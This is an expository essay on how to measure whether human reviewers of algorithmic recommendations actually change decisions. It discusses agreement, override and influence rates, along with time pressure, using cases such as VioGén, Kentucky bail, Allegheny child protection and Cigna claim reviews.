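The employer in the recruitment round could show which files its manager had read, but it is harder to show whether the reading changed any decisions. Most organisations start by measuring how often users agree with the tool, because the software already records this. Suppose the benefits office finds that its caseworkers signed 950 of last week's 1,000 recommendations unchanged and overrode 50.

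Caseworkers can reach a 95% agreement rate with a tool in several ways. They may rubber-stamp its recommendations. They may examine every file and agree because the tool is right. They may defer to the tool and change only the recommendations that are most obviously wrong. Or they may examine the files and make the same mistakes as the tool, for instance because both rely on an outdated tax record.

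Measuring how much caseworkers change the outcome requires knowing what each would have decided without the recommendation, and counting more weeks will not reveal that. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes the same gap in data on bail judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. When a judge sees a recommendation and agrees with it, nobody can observe what that judge would have decided alone.

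### The 95% figure from Spain

Spain's interior ministry uses a system called VioGén to assess the risk of repeated violence against women by partners and former partners. When a woman reports an attack, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators on a form as present or not present. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines what police protection she receives. According to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, officers keep the assigned level in 95% of cases. Eticas infers from this that officers are delegating the decision to the system.

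The figure alone cannot support that inference. Eticas took it from a 2014 publication and could not check it because the ministry had not accepted its offer of a free internal audit, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The ministry has also revised the form since then. Eticas once restates the figure as 95% of *officers*, which would be a different finding, since a few officers could account for all the changes.

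The system's rules also affect the 95% figure. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, so the figure includes any cases in which an officer thought the level was too high. Officers also fill in the form themselves, so one who believes a woman is in danger could mark a doubtful indicator as present and get the level they want without overriding the system. The case would then count as agreement even though the officer had decided the outcome. Eticas does not establish how often this happens.

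Eticas cites better evidence of deference, a 2020 observation that officers relied on the system more when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload does not make a tool more accurate, so it is hard to attribute the change to officers having more reason to agree. But Eticas gives no numbers for the increase in reliance.

Individual tragedies do not show how much the user changes the outcome either. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The same article credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. A low rating does not rule out an attack, and an officer who had considered the case carefully might have accepted the same rating.

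### Three measures

Three measures together give a much better picture than the agreement rate:

1. **Override rate.** The share of all cases in which the user overrides the recommendation.
2. **Errors caught and spoiled.** The share of wrong recommendations that the user corrects, set against the share of right recommendations that the user turns into wrong decisions.
3. **Influence.** The agreement rate when users see the recommendation, minus the agreement rate when it is hidden from them.

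The benefits office can see from its logs that caseworkers override the tool in 5% of cases, but it can learn little from this rate alone. The tool is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, and two groups of caseworkers could each override it 50 times but correct different numbers of those errors.

| | Careful caseworkers | Careless caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 45 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
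| Right recommendations spoiled | 5 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 60 | 130 |

The last row is the tool's own errors, minus those the caseworkers caught, plus those they introduced: 100 − 45 + 5 = 60 for the careful caseworkers and 100 − 10 + 40 = 130 for the careless ones. Sending out every recommendation unread would have produced 100 errors, so applicants would be better off if the careless caseworkers stopped using their freedom to override the tool.

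Spoiled cases matter because there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one. In 1,000 cases, a caseworker who spoils 1% of the right recommendations creates nine errors and must catch 9% of the wrong ones to offset them. If the tool were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the same 1% would create about ten errors, with only one to catch. Users who improve on the results of a mediocre tool can therefore worsen those of a very good one, even if their skill stays the same.

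This arithmetic assumes only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. VioGén has five levels, so an officer can replace one wrong level with another.

To measure influence, the office has to hide the recommendation in some cases. Suppose that caseworkers who do not see it make the same decision as the tool in 80% of cases, while those who do see it agree in 95%. The recommendation's influence is then 15 percentage points, and most of the agreement that looked like rubber-stamping would have occurred anyway. Still, seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by three quarters, from 200 to 50 of every 1,000 cases. This is a net figure, since a few caseworkers may also have moved away from the tool because they distrust it.

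Influence measures how far the tool moves decisions, so the office has to look at errors to find out whether it moves them in the right direction. Suppose that the unaided caseworkers would have departed from 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 140 of the 900 right ones. They would have made 180 wrong decisions, 40 of them the same as the tool's. If seeing the recommendations makes them decide like the careful caseworkers, their errors fall to 60, although they catch 45 of the tool's mistakes instead of 60. If it makes them decide like the careless ones, their errors fall to 130, which is still more than the 100 the tool would make alone. The influence is 15 points in both cases.

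### Kentucky: frequent disagreement, strong influence

Bail decisions in Kentucky show that an agreement rate can also mislead in the other direction. After an arrest, a court officer telephones a judge, describes the case, and gets a decision within minutes. From March 2011, the officers used a points-based checklist to rate defendants as low, moderate or high risk for missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011, a new law kept the same checklist but added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of anyone at low or moderate risk.

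*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, in about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

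Judges therefore followed the recommendation in somewhat under half of the cases it covered. Its influence was still 15 points, the same as in the benefits office, where the agreement rate was 95%. Anyone looking only at the judges' agreement rate would wrongly conclude that they largely ignored the recommendation. Judges could override it by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

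The agreement rate also depended on the cut-off the legislature chose. The recommendation applied to defendants who scored below 14, which was 90% of them. A cut-off of around 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Judges would then have agreed with the recommendation more often, although following it would have required little change from them.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 15 points may come from judges who had not been hearing the prediction at all. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and concludes that for defendants near the cut-off the recommendation by itself increased release without money bail by 30–40%. The absolute change is smaller. Before adjusting for judges' earlier use of the risk level, the effect near the cut-off was 6.2 percentage points on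 a baseline of 16%.

Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge could see without a checklist that they were low risk, so the rating could hardly have added any new information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 points.

If the recommendation did not change what judges believed about defendants, it must have changed something else. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

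*chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct*

where the costs are the blame the judge expects. The recommendation leaves both chances as they were, but lowers the cost of misconduct, because a judge whose released defendant commits a crime can point to the legislature. The results fit this explanation without proving it, since the court data contain nothing about blame. Judges may simply have thought that they ought to do what the legislature had asked.

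Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the Kentucky law, from 2018, evaluated the whole package of changes rather than the recommendation alone. Later researchers cite it as evidence that risk tools change less in practice than their supporters expected. Her findings and Albright's can both be true, because many defendants who face money bail pay it and go home. A large shift in bail decisions can therefore produce a smaller shift in who stays in jail. Albright's estimates also don't show whether the additional lenient decisions were right.

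### Allegheny County: when the score is known to be wrong

To find out how many errors users catch, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made it possible to identify them. Staff on the county's child protection hotline decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the screen displays "mandatory screen-in", and a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

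The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Most were the same or close. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

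People who never looked at the score would also disagree more with the wrong scores than with the right ones if their own judgement was any good, so this result alone would not show that the screeners were correcting the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore first compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. They found a marked change, so the screeners were using the score and were still able to depart from it when it was wrong. Rittenhouse (2026) also found that the tool affected decisions in Allegheny County, where it reduced the gap between Black and White children in investigations and removals from home.

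The screeners had a considerable advantage over the caseworker with the outdated tax record because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history themselves. A score based on missing records might therefore strike them as odd. The study is good evidence that people can catch errors when they have separate information about the case, but it gives little reason to expect the same of users who have only the information the tool uses.

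A score counted as wrong here if it differed from what the model should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score may be a poor guide to whether a particular child is in danger. The fault therefore showed how screeners respond to miscalculated scores, but not how well they notice when a correctly calculated score is misleading for a particular family.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

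The most direct way to measure influence is to randomly select which cases come with a recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they call the first field experiment of this kind. It took place in Dane County and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that adds up points for nine factors. A judge received the risk scores and a recommendation before the first hearing in randomly selected cases, and decided without them in the rest.

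Cases were randomly assigned to the two groups, so any systematic difference in the decisions comes from the tool. Later researchers group the trial with studies that found such tools to have uneven, modest or statistically insignificant effects. But the first analysis covered only one judge, and another might respond differently. The same judge also handled both groups of cases, and might have learned from the tool what to look for and applied it when the tool was hidden. That would make the tool's influence look smaller than it was.

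Measuring whether the judge's decisions improved is harder. Some errors stay hidden, because if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime outside. In Dane County, judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and neither choice fully determines whether the person goes free. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the same trial, points out that it had no group in which the tool decided alone. The trial can compare judges who have the tool with judges who do not, but establishing whether either does better than the tool by itself takes further statistical work.

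Randomised studies in child protection have found clearer effects. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score together with the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and more services for the children with the highest predicted risk, but changed little for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, which suggests the influence was beneficial. Averaging over all the children would have diluted the effect, so influence is worth calculating separately for high, middle and low scores.

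In another trial, reported in Grimon and Mills' *Better Together?* (2025) and covering 4,681 reports, teams could choose whether to look at the risk score, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. A log like this shows that teams opened the tool, but finding out whether it affected them requires a comparison with the teams that had no access.

An organisation that cannot run an experiment may be able to find a natural experiment in its own records. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large US county where, for technical reasons, the software could display a risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. The afternoon sessions served as a comparison group within about 130,000 observations. This comparison is limited because mornings and afternoons may also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of reports that come in or how tired the staff are.

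### Listening to users discuss the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of caseworkers thinking aloud to study their reasoning, which these comparisons don't show. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to receive a score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report and looked at the score only after reaching a view.

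They changed their decision because of the score only twice. Both times they had decided against an investigation and reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other). Otherwise, they welcomed scores that matched their view, called mid-range scores useless, and explained away scores that contradicted them. For example, one team decided against investigating a child with a score of 19, reasoning that the family's problems were in the past and that the agency had already looked into them.

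Some of these explanations were well founded. The model did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect an injury that a teacher had just described. Others were guesses by caseworkers who did not understand the model, some of whom admitted that they had not read the training material. Caseworkers questioned a score only when it disagreed with them, so they were unlikely to notice an error they shared with the tool.

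Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between the scores and the decisions. The estimate is imprecise, so this is weak evidence that the teams disregarded the scores. Within the usual margin of error, a score ten points higher could have gone with odds of investigation anywhere from more than 60% lower to almost 80% higher. Readers also cannot calculate a rate from the two changed decisions, because only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see a score.

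The circumstances also favoured independence, because the tool was new, the teams knew researchers were recording them, and the procedure required them to form a view before seeing the score. People may be reluctant to abandon a decision they have just argued for in front of colleagues, so the same score might have had more influence at the start of the meeting. In a larger trial in the county, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, much as in Northampton.

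### When a score changes what people care about

All three measures record only whether a decision matches the tool, but a score can also affect how users weigh one consideration against another. In experiments published in 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting government loans. Seeing a risk assessment changed how high participants thought the risk was and how they factored it into their decisions. They became more sensitive to differences in risk when deciding whether to release defendants. In the loan decisions, they became more cautious and lent less money.

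Avoiding risk is only one aim of decisions about pretrial release or loans. A judge must also respect the liberty of people who have not been convicted, and a loan programme exists to help people who may not be able to repay. If a risk score draws users' attention to risk, they may predict more accurately and still make worse decisions. An office that counted only unpaid loans would record these worse decisions as an improvement.

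The participants were not officials and no real defendant went to jail, so the size of the effect in a courtroom is uncertain. But among the Kentucky judges Albright studied, the output also seems to have changed decisions without changing beliefs about the risk. To detect such a shift, an organisation can compare the overall rate of refusals or detentions with and without the tool, in addition to measuring agreement in individual cases.

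### Why laboratories and workplaces disagree

Laboratory studies often find that people follow bad advice from a machine. The radiologists did too, and their accuracy fell when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but the Douglas County caseworkers mostly disregarded bad advice. Professional status alone does not explain the difference, since the radiologists were also professionals and the Kentucky judges shifted their decisions in response to an algorithm.

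The type of task is part of the explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a cockpit or a disease in a patient, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, mostly concerns forecasts, such as how a student will perform or how much a shop will sell. Even the best forecasts are often wrong, so people who use forecasting tools soon see them make mistakes.

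How much users change the outcome also depends on what they know. Experiments designed for a clean comparison usually give participants only a short description and a score, so following the score may be the sensible choice. A caseworker may also know that a caller is in the middle of a custody dispute, or that a social worker is already visiting the family. According to the same review, time pressure and complex tasks push users towards over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision tends to reduce it. The Douglas County teams had time to consider their decisions and had to convince colleagues.

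Finally, a workplace tool often predicts something other than what the user has to decide. The Douglas County score predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but caseworkers must judge whether today's report justifies a visit. They can trust the prediction completely and still decide against a visit. Some decisions that seem to disregard the score are therefore reasonable, and it would be a mistake to count every departure from a high score as an error.

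Laboratory experimenters know the right answer and can count how many errors people catch, but they cannot reproduce years of experience or the fear of a child's death. Workplace studies observe people under real pressure, but the right answer is often unknown and people usually don't record the reasons for their decisions.

### Taking the measurements in one office

The benefits office can begin with the 50 files in which its caseworkers overrode the tool's recommendation. An experienced colleague re-examines them without knowing what the tool or the caseworker decided. These files include every error the caseworkers caught and every correct recommendation they replaced with a wrong decision, so they are enough to show whether the overrides do more good than harm. For example, 45 good overrides and 5 bad ones would be easy to distinguish from 10 good and 40 bad.

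The errors that the caseworkers missed are harder to find because they are among the 950 files signed unchanged. The careful caseworkers would have left 55 errors there and the careless ones 90. A random sample of 100 of these files would contain about six errors for the careful caseworkers and nine or ten for the careless ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The office would need a much larger sample, or it could plant test cases whose answers it already knows.

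To measure the tool's influence, the office can hide the recommendation in randomly chosen files and let the caseworkers decide them as usual. With 100 hidden and 100 visible files, an estimated effect of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. That would be enough to establish that the tool has some influence, but not whether it is slight or strong. Several weeks of files would narrow the range.

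In some services, hiding the output is unacceptable. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group for VioGén impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons, since it could mean withholding an assessment from women in danger. The alternative is to have users record their own view before they see the output, then count how often they change that view. As the Douglas County meetings suggest, this count may understate the influence the tool would have if users saw its output first.

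The office should break down whatever it measures by user. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Experience may account for some of the variation. At a child abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer staff made decisions that matched the risk scores more closely than did colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. In the benefits office, if five caseworkers each handle 200 files, an agreement rate of 95% could come from four who override nothing and a fifth who overrides 50.

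## Giving the user enough time for each case

A caseworker who never overrides the tool may not have had time to find anything wrong. The benefits office's figure of twelve minutes per file is based on its five caseworkers doing nothing else all week. If meetings, phone calls and letters leave each of them 30 hours a week for files, they have 9,000 minutes in total for 1,000 files, or nine minutes per file. Whether nine minutes is enough depends on how much there is to read and on what people do when they have to rush.

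### How time pressure changes a decision

People in a hurry take in less of the available information and keep less of it in mind. They are also more prone to *anchoring*, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information they see. According to research reviewed in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and people stop adjusting sooner under time pressure. If the first thing on the caseworker's screen is "refuse", a hurried decision will tend to be closer to a refusal than the file justifies.

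Stopping early can be sensible. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat it as a trade-off between accuracy and time. People stop once they reach a plausible answer, and a recommendation gives the caseworker one before they have read anything. Hurried caseworkers would therefore still catch absurd recommendations but miss mistakes that look ordinary, such as a mistaken refusal on the grounds that an applicant's income is slightly too high.

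Rastogi and colleagues also describe anchoring mathematically. Applied to a benefits claim, their formula is

*odds of granting = (evidence in the file)ᵃ × (recommendation)ᵇ × (prior odds)ᶜ*

The first two brackets measure how much more likely that evidence, or that recommendation, is for an applicant who qualifies than for one who does not. The prior odds are what the caseworker believed beforehand. Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1. An anchored person has a *b* above 1 and gives the other evidence less weight.

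Suppose an applicant's bank statements are 20 times more likely for someone who qualifies than for someone who doesn't. The tool recommends refusal and is right nine times in ten, which counts 9 to 1 against the applicant. If the prior odds are even, a caseworker who reads the statements fully gets odds of 20 ÷ 9, or about 2 to 1 in favour of granting. A second caseworker trusts the tool equally but skims the statements, so *a* falls to 0.5. The evidence then counts for only √20, or about 4.5, and the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of refusing. Time pressure can therefore make users agree with a tool more often without trusting it more, because they learn less about the case themselves.

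### Deadlines, quotas and systems that do not wait

A deadline limits how long a user can spend on a case. Kentucky judges who set bail by telephone had to decide within minutes, however complicated the case was. A user with so little time needs the relevant information ready at the start, or the power to postpone the decision.

The benefits office has a quota instead. Its caseworkers can spend 40 minutes on a difficult file if they make up the time elsewhere, so the pressure falls mostly on files that look easy. Since a plausible recommendation makes a file look easy, the tool may influence which files they read as well as what they decide. Quotas are common in medicine too. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that pathologists have a volume of specimens to get through rather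 than a countdown for each one.

In other workplaces the system acts before anyone can respond. Drivers of partly automated cars, for example, need 10 seconds to regain basic control. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels almost 280 metres in that time, and about a kilometre before they have adequate control. Greater care by the driver would do little to shorten these distances. The EDPS warns organisations not to assume that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual situation, and recommends built-in safeguards that make it halt or change what it is doing. An office can create the same problem without fast machinery if its software stops a benefit payment overnight and a caseworker sees the file only the next morning.

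### Recorded review times

The best-known recorded review time is an average of 1.2 seconds per refused claim, at the American health insurer Cigna. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which the company accepted the treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. The average comes from internal documents, which showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022.

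At that rate, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace, 50 claims in 10 seconds. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even a doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that the software simply matches codes, is neither AI nor an algorithm, and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. Cigna also pointed out that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. When patients sued, the company argued that the review happens only after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra even if their claim is refused,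 according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

These points are relevant to how much harm the refusals did, but not to how long a doctor looked at a claim. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't matter here either.

The reviews were short for financial reasons. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for refusing a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor review it, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to its list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. On those figures, individual review would have cost more than the refusals saved. The former executive who helped develop the system said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

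EU border guards have 12 seconds to judge a traveller, according to a 2014 publication that Wagner cites. This is weaker evidence because the figure does not measure how long guards spend on a lead from an algorithm. Wagner infers that they would hardly have much longer for that, which is reasonable but untested.

Recorded times are more useful for ruling out a proper review than for confirming one. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but nine minutes logged on a benefits file may include an unrelated phone call and a break.

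### Experiments that vary the time

Recorded times do not show what the same users would have decided with more time to think. Experimenters can find out by giving people different amounts of time for similar cases.

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 people, recruited online, to predict whether students would pass a class. The participants first practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students while seeing the AI's predictions, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to give participants good reason to disagree. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time at every time limit, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree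 in general. Each person saw only two reversed predictions per time limit, and the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large.

Swaroop and colleagues found a similar effect with logic puzzles, in which people used a set of rules to choose a medicine for an imaginary alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the 316 participants saw a timer and were advised to spend no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle, though nothing happened if they went over. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, the timer increased how often they followed wrong or inferior advice from 41% to 59% and reduced their time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41.

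Even so, the accuracy of people with AI fell only from 77% to 74%, counting the inferior medicine as half right. Without AI, people's accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Relying on a fairly good tool was therefore a reasonable way to cope with the timer, even though it meant accepting more of the tool's mistakes. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would see almost no harm from the time pressure.

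#### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The participants in those two studies were not professionals, but Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a particular genetic test.

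Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 estimates that participants made with the AI, or about 7%. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the mistakes were larger with the countdown. In these cases, the final estimates were wrong by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points without it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, helps explain how the errors could grow without becoming more frequent. It models each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Under the countdown, the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, while the AI's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. If the AI's estimate is 30 points above the expert's, this change moves the final estimate only about two points closer to the AI's, which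 will seldom carry it across the 25% line. The shift may therefore not show up in a count of reversed decisions, but it matters wherever users set an amount, such as the size of a benefit or the length of a sanction.

With only 19 cases on each side, the experiment could also have missed a real change in frequency. Time pressure did not cancel out the AI's benefits. Experts with the AI and the countdown were off by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 for experts who worked alone without a time limit.

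#### When pressure does not increase reliance

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people with more time for their final answer were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion. Participants answered alone, saw the suggestion and then gave a final answer. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects there were. The effect of the time they had for their first answer depended on the task.

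These findings are compatible with the others if time pressure favours whichever answer a person has first. A hurried user tends to keep a recommendation that is already on the screen, but users who have already committed to an answer need time to be persuaded out of it, and may reject good advice along with bad if they are hurried. This explanation does not fit every result. Some of Swaroop and colleagues' participants also answered before they saw the AI's advice, and the timer seems to have made them slightly more likely to follow it when it was wrong or inferior (44% of the time with the timer, 36% without). The researchers did not vary the time for the two stages separately, so the pressure may have fallen mainly on the first.

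In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, the timer had no significant effect on how often people followed bad advice. Each participant worked both with and without a timer, in four alternating five-minute blocks. After a timed block, they kept working quickly even without the timer. Caseworkers may likewise keep the habits they formed under a quota after their office lifts it, although habits formed during a few minutes of puzzles may differ from those formed over years of casework.

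*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested people on spotting fake reviews. It found that time limits and financial incentives could improve or worsen their use of AI advice, depending on the explanation that came with it.

*Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance as "robust", citing Swaroop and Rosbach among others. It uses this supposed effect to check a new measure of reliance, giving 20 people one hour for a programming task and another 20 people four hours. The evidence is more mixed than that. Pressure fairly consistently makes people faster and often makes them rely more on advice they can already see, but it does not always make them accept more wrong answers.

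All of these experiments were also short. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found only 51 that dealt with how users' behaviour changes as they get used to a tool.

### A time budget for the benefits office

The office can find out how many minutes a file needs by timing experienced caseworkers as they decide a sample of ordinary files without the recommendation. This figure cannot be taken from the experiments. If the caseworkers take 20 minutes per file on average, the office's 9,000 minutes cover at most 450 of the 1,000 files, with no time left for the other 550.

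Suppose also that an independent reading catches 60% of the tool's errors and introduces none. The tool is wrong in 100 cases, so the office could expect these results:

| Plan | Files read in full | Errors caught | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Read 450 files chosen at random | 450 | 27 | 73 |
| Read the 450 least certain cases, if they contain 80 of the errors | 450 | 48 | 52 |
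| Hire enough staff to read everything | 1,000 | 60 | 40 |

The office could instead give every file nine minutes. This would catch more errors than fully reading 450 random files if a nine-minute reading caught more than 27% of the errors, which is 45% of what a full reading catches. That is possible if most errors are visible on the first page, but unlikely if the caseworker needs the first eight minutes to open the bank statements and work out what the applicant earns.

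### More staff or fewer cases

Reading every file would take 20,000 minutes a week, or about 333 hours. At 30 hours per caseworker, the office would need twelve, seven more than it has. Hiring them is the most expensive remedy, and the new staff might at first catch fewer errors than assumed in the table. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, and newer staff at the child abuse hotline followed its scores more closely than their colleagues did.

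Reducing the number of cases costs less in salaries but makes applicants wait. If the five caseworkers read every file in full, they finish 450 a week while 1,000 arrive. After four weeks, 2,200 people are waiting, and clearing that queue would take almost five weeks even if no new applications arrived. The office can avoid this backlog only if some applications no longer need a caseworker, for instance because the law lets it grant the simplest ones automatically.

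### Reading selected cases in full

Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time between cases in which the AI is confident and cases in which it is not. Their rule gives the confident cases the minimum and the uncertain ones everything that remains:

*(share of uncertain cases × time for each) + (share of confident cases × time for each) = average time per case*

If the tool is uncertain about 400 of the 1,000 files and the office allows two minutes for each of the other 600, each of the 400 gets (9 − 0.6 × 2) ÷ 0.4 = 19.5 minutes, which is almost enough for an independent reading.

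The rule is optimal only if more time never reduces accuracy on low-confidence cases and never increases it on high-confidence ones. The second condition is doubtful in the benefits office. If the tax record is out of date, the tool may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and two minutes will not be enough to discover the error. To learn how often this happens, the office would have to reserve some full readings for randomly chosen high-confidence cases.

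There are reasons besides confidence to read a file. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should pass a case to a person when, for example, an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income. Caseworkers can also select files by the harm a mistake would do. If the tool recommends 300 refusals, they can read all of them in 6,000 minutes and still have about four minutes for each of the 700 grants. This protects eligible applicants from losing their income, but it lets more mistaken grants through.

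Whichever rule the office chooses, the decisions on any files that nobody opens remain solely automated.

### Pausing before the decision takes effect

When a system acts too quickly, the office can hold each refusal or payment stop for a week, which gives a caseworker time to prevent it. Someone whose existing payments continue in the meantime loses nothing by the delay, but a new applicant may spend the week without money, so it makes sense to let grants go out immediately.

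A pause does not help with a quota, because it adds no working hours. Caseworkers still receive 1,000 files every week and have 9,000 minutes for them. Unless someone has time set aside for the held cases, the refusals will go out unread a week later.

### Why extra time alone is not enough

Rastogi and colleagues tested their rule on 479 people with the same student-prediction task. This time, participants also saw three facts about each student that the AI did not use, including how many hours the student studied, so they could contribute information the AI lacked. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per case. The other four groups saw the AI's predictions. The first of these had 18 seconds for every case, the second had 10 or 25 seconds at random, and the third had 25 seconds when the AI was uncertain and 10 when it was confident. The fourth had the same time limits as the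 third and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

The important cases were those in which the AI was uncertain and wrong. People who had 18 seconds got 36.4% of these right, and people who had 25 seconds under the new rule got 37.5%. Those who also saw that the AI's confidence was low got 43.8% right. People who had 25 seconds and never saw the AI's prediction got 61.8% right. The extra time did very little to undo the effect of seeing a wrong answer, and the confidence label recovered only part of the loss. Every group that saw the label also had the extra time, so the experiment did not test whether the label would have worked without it.

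The rule also did not improve overall accuracy. All the groups, including the one without the AI, got between 61% and 62% of cases right, because the AI helped in some cases and misled people in others. The group that had more time only for uncertain cases and received no explanation also became less willing to follow the AI when its confidence was high. The researchers suspect that the long pauses on uncertain predictions made the AI seem worse than it was.

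Forcing users to wait does not guarantee that they think, either. In the first student experiment, participants could not move on until the time ran out, but 32 of the 47 said that they used all of it only occasionally, rarely or never. If a benefits screen locked the "confirm" button for nine minutes, the logs would show at least nine minutes per case even if the caseworker spent little of that time considering it. Even time that people choose to spend may not help. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong and still did worse on them than on the others.

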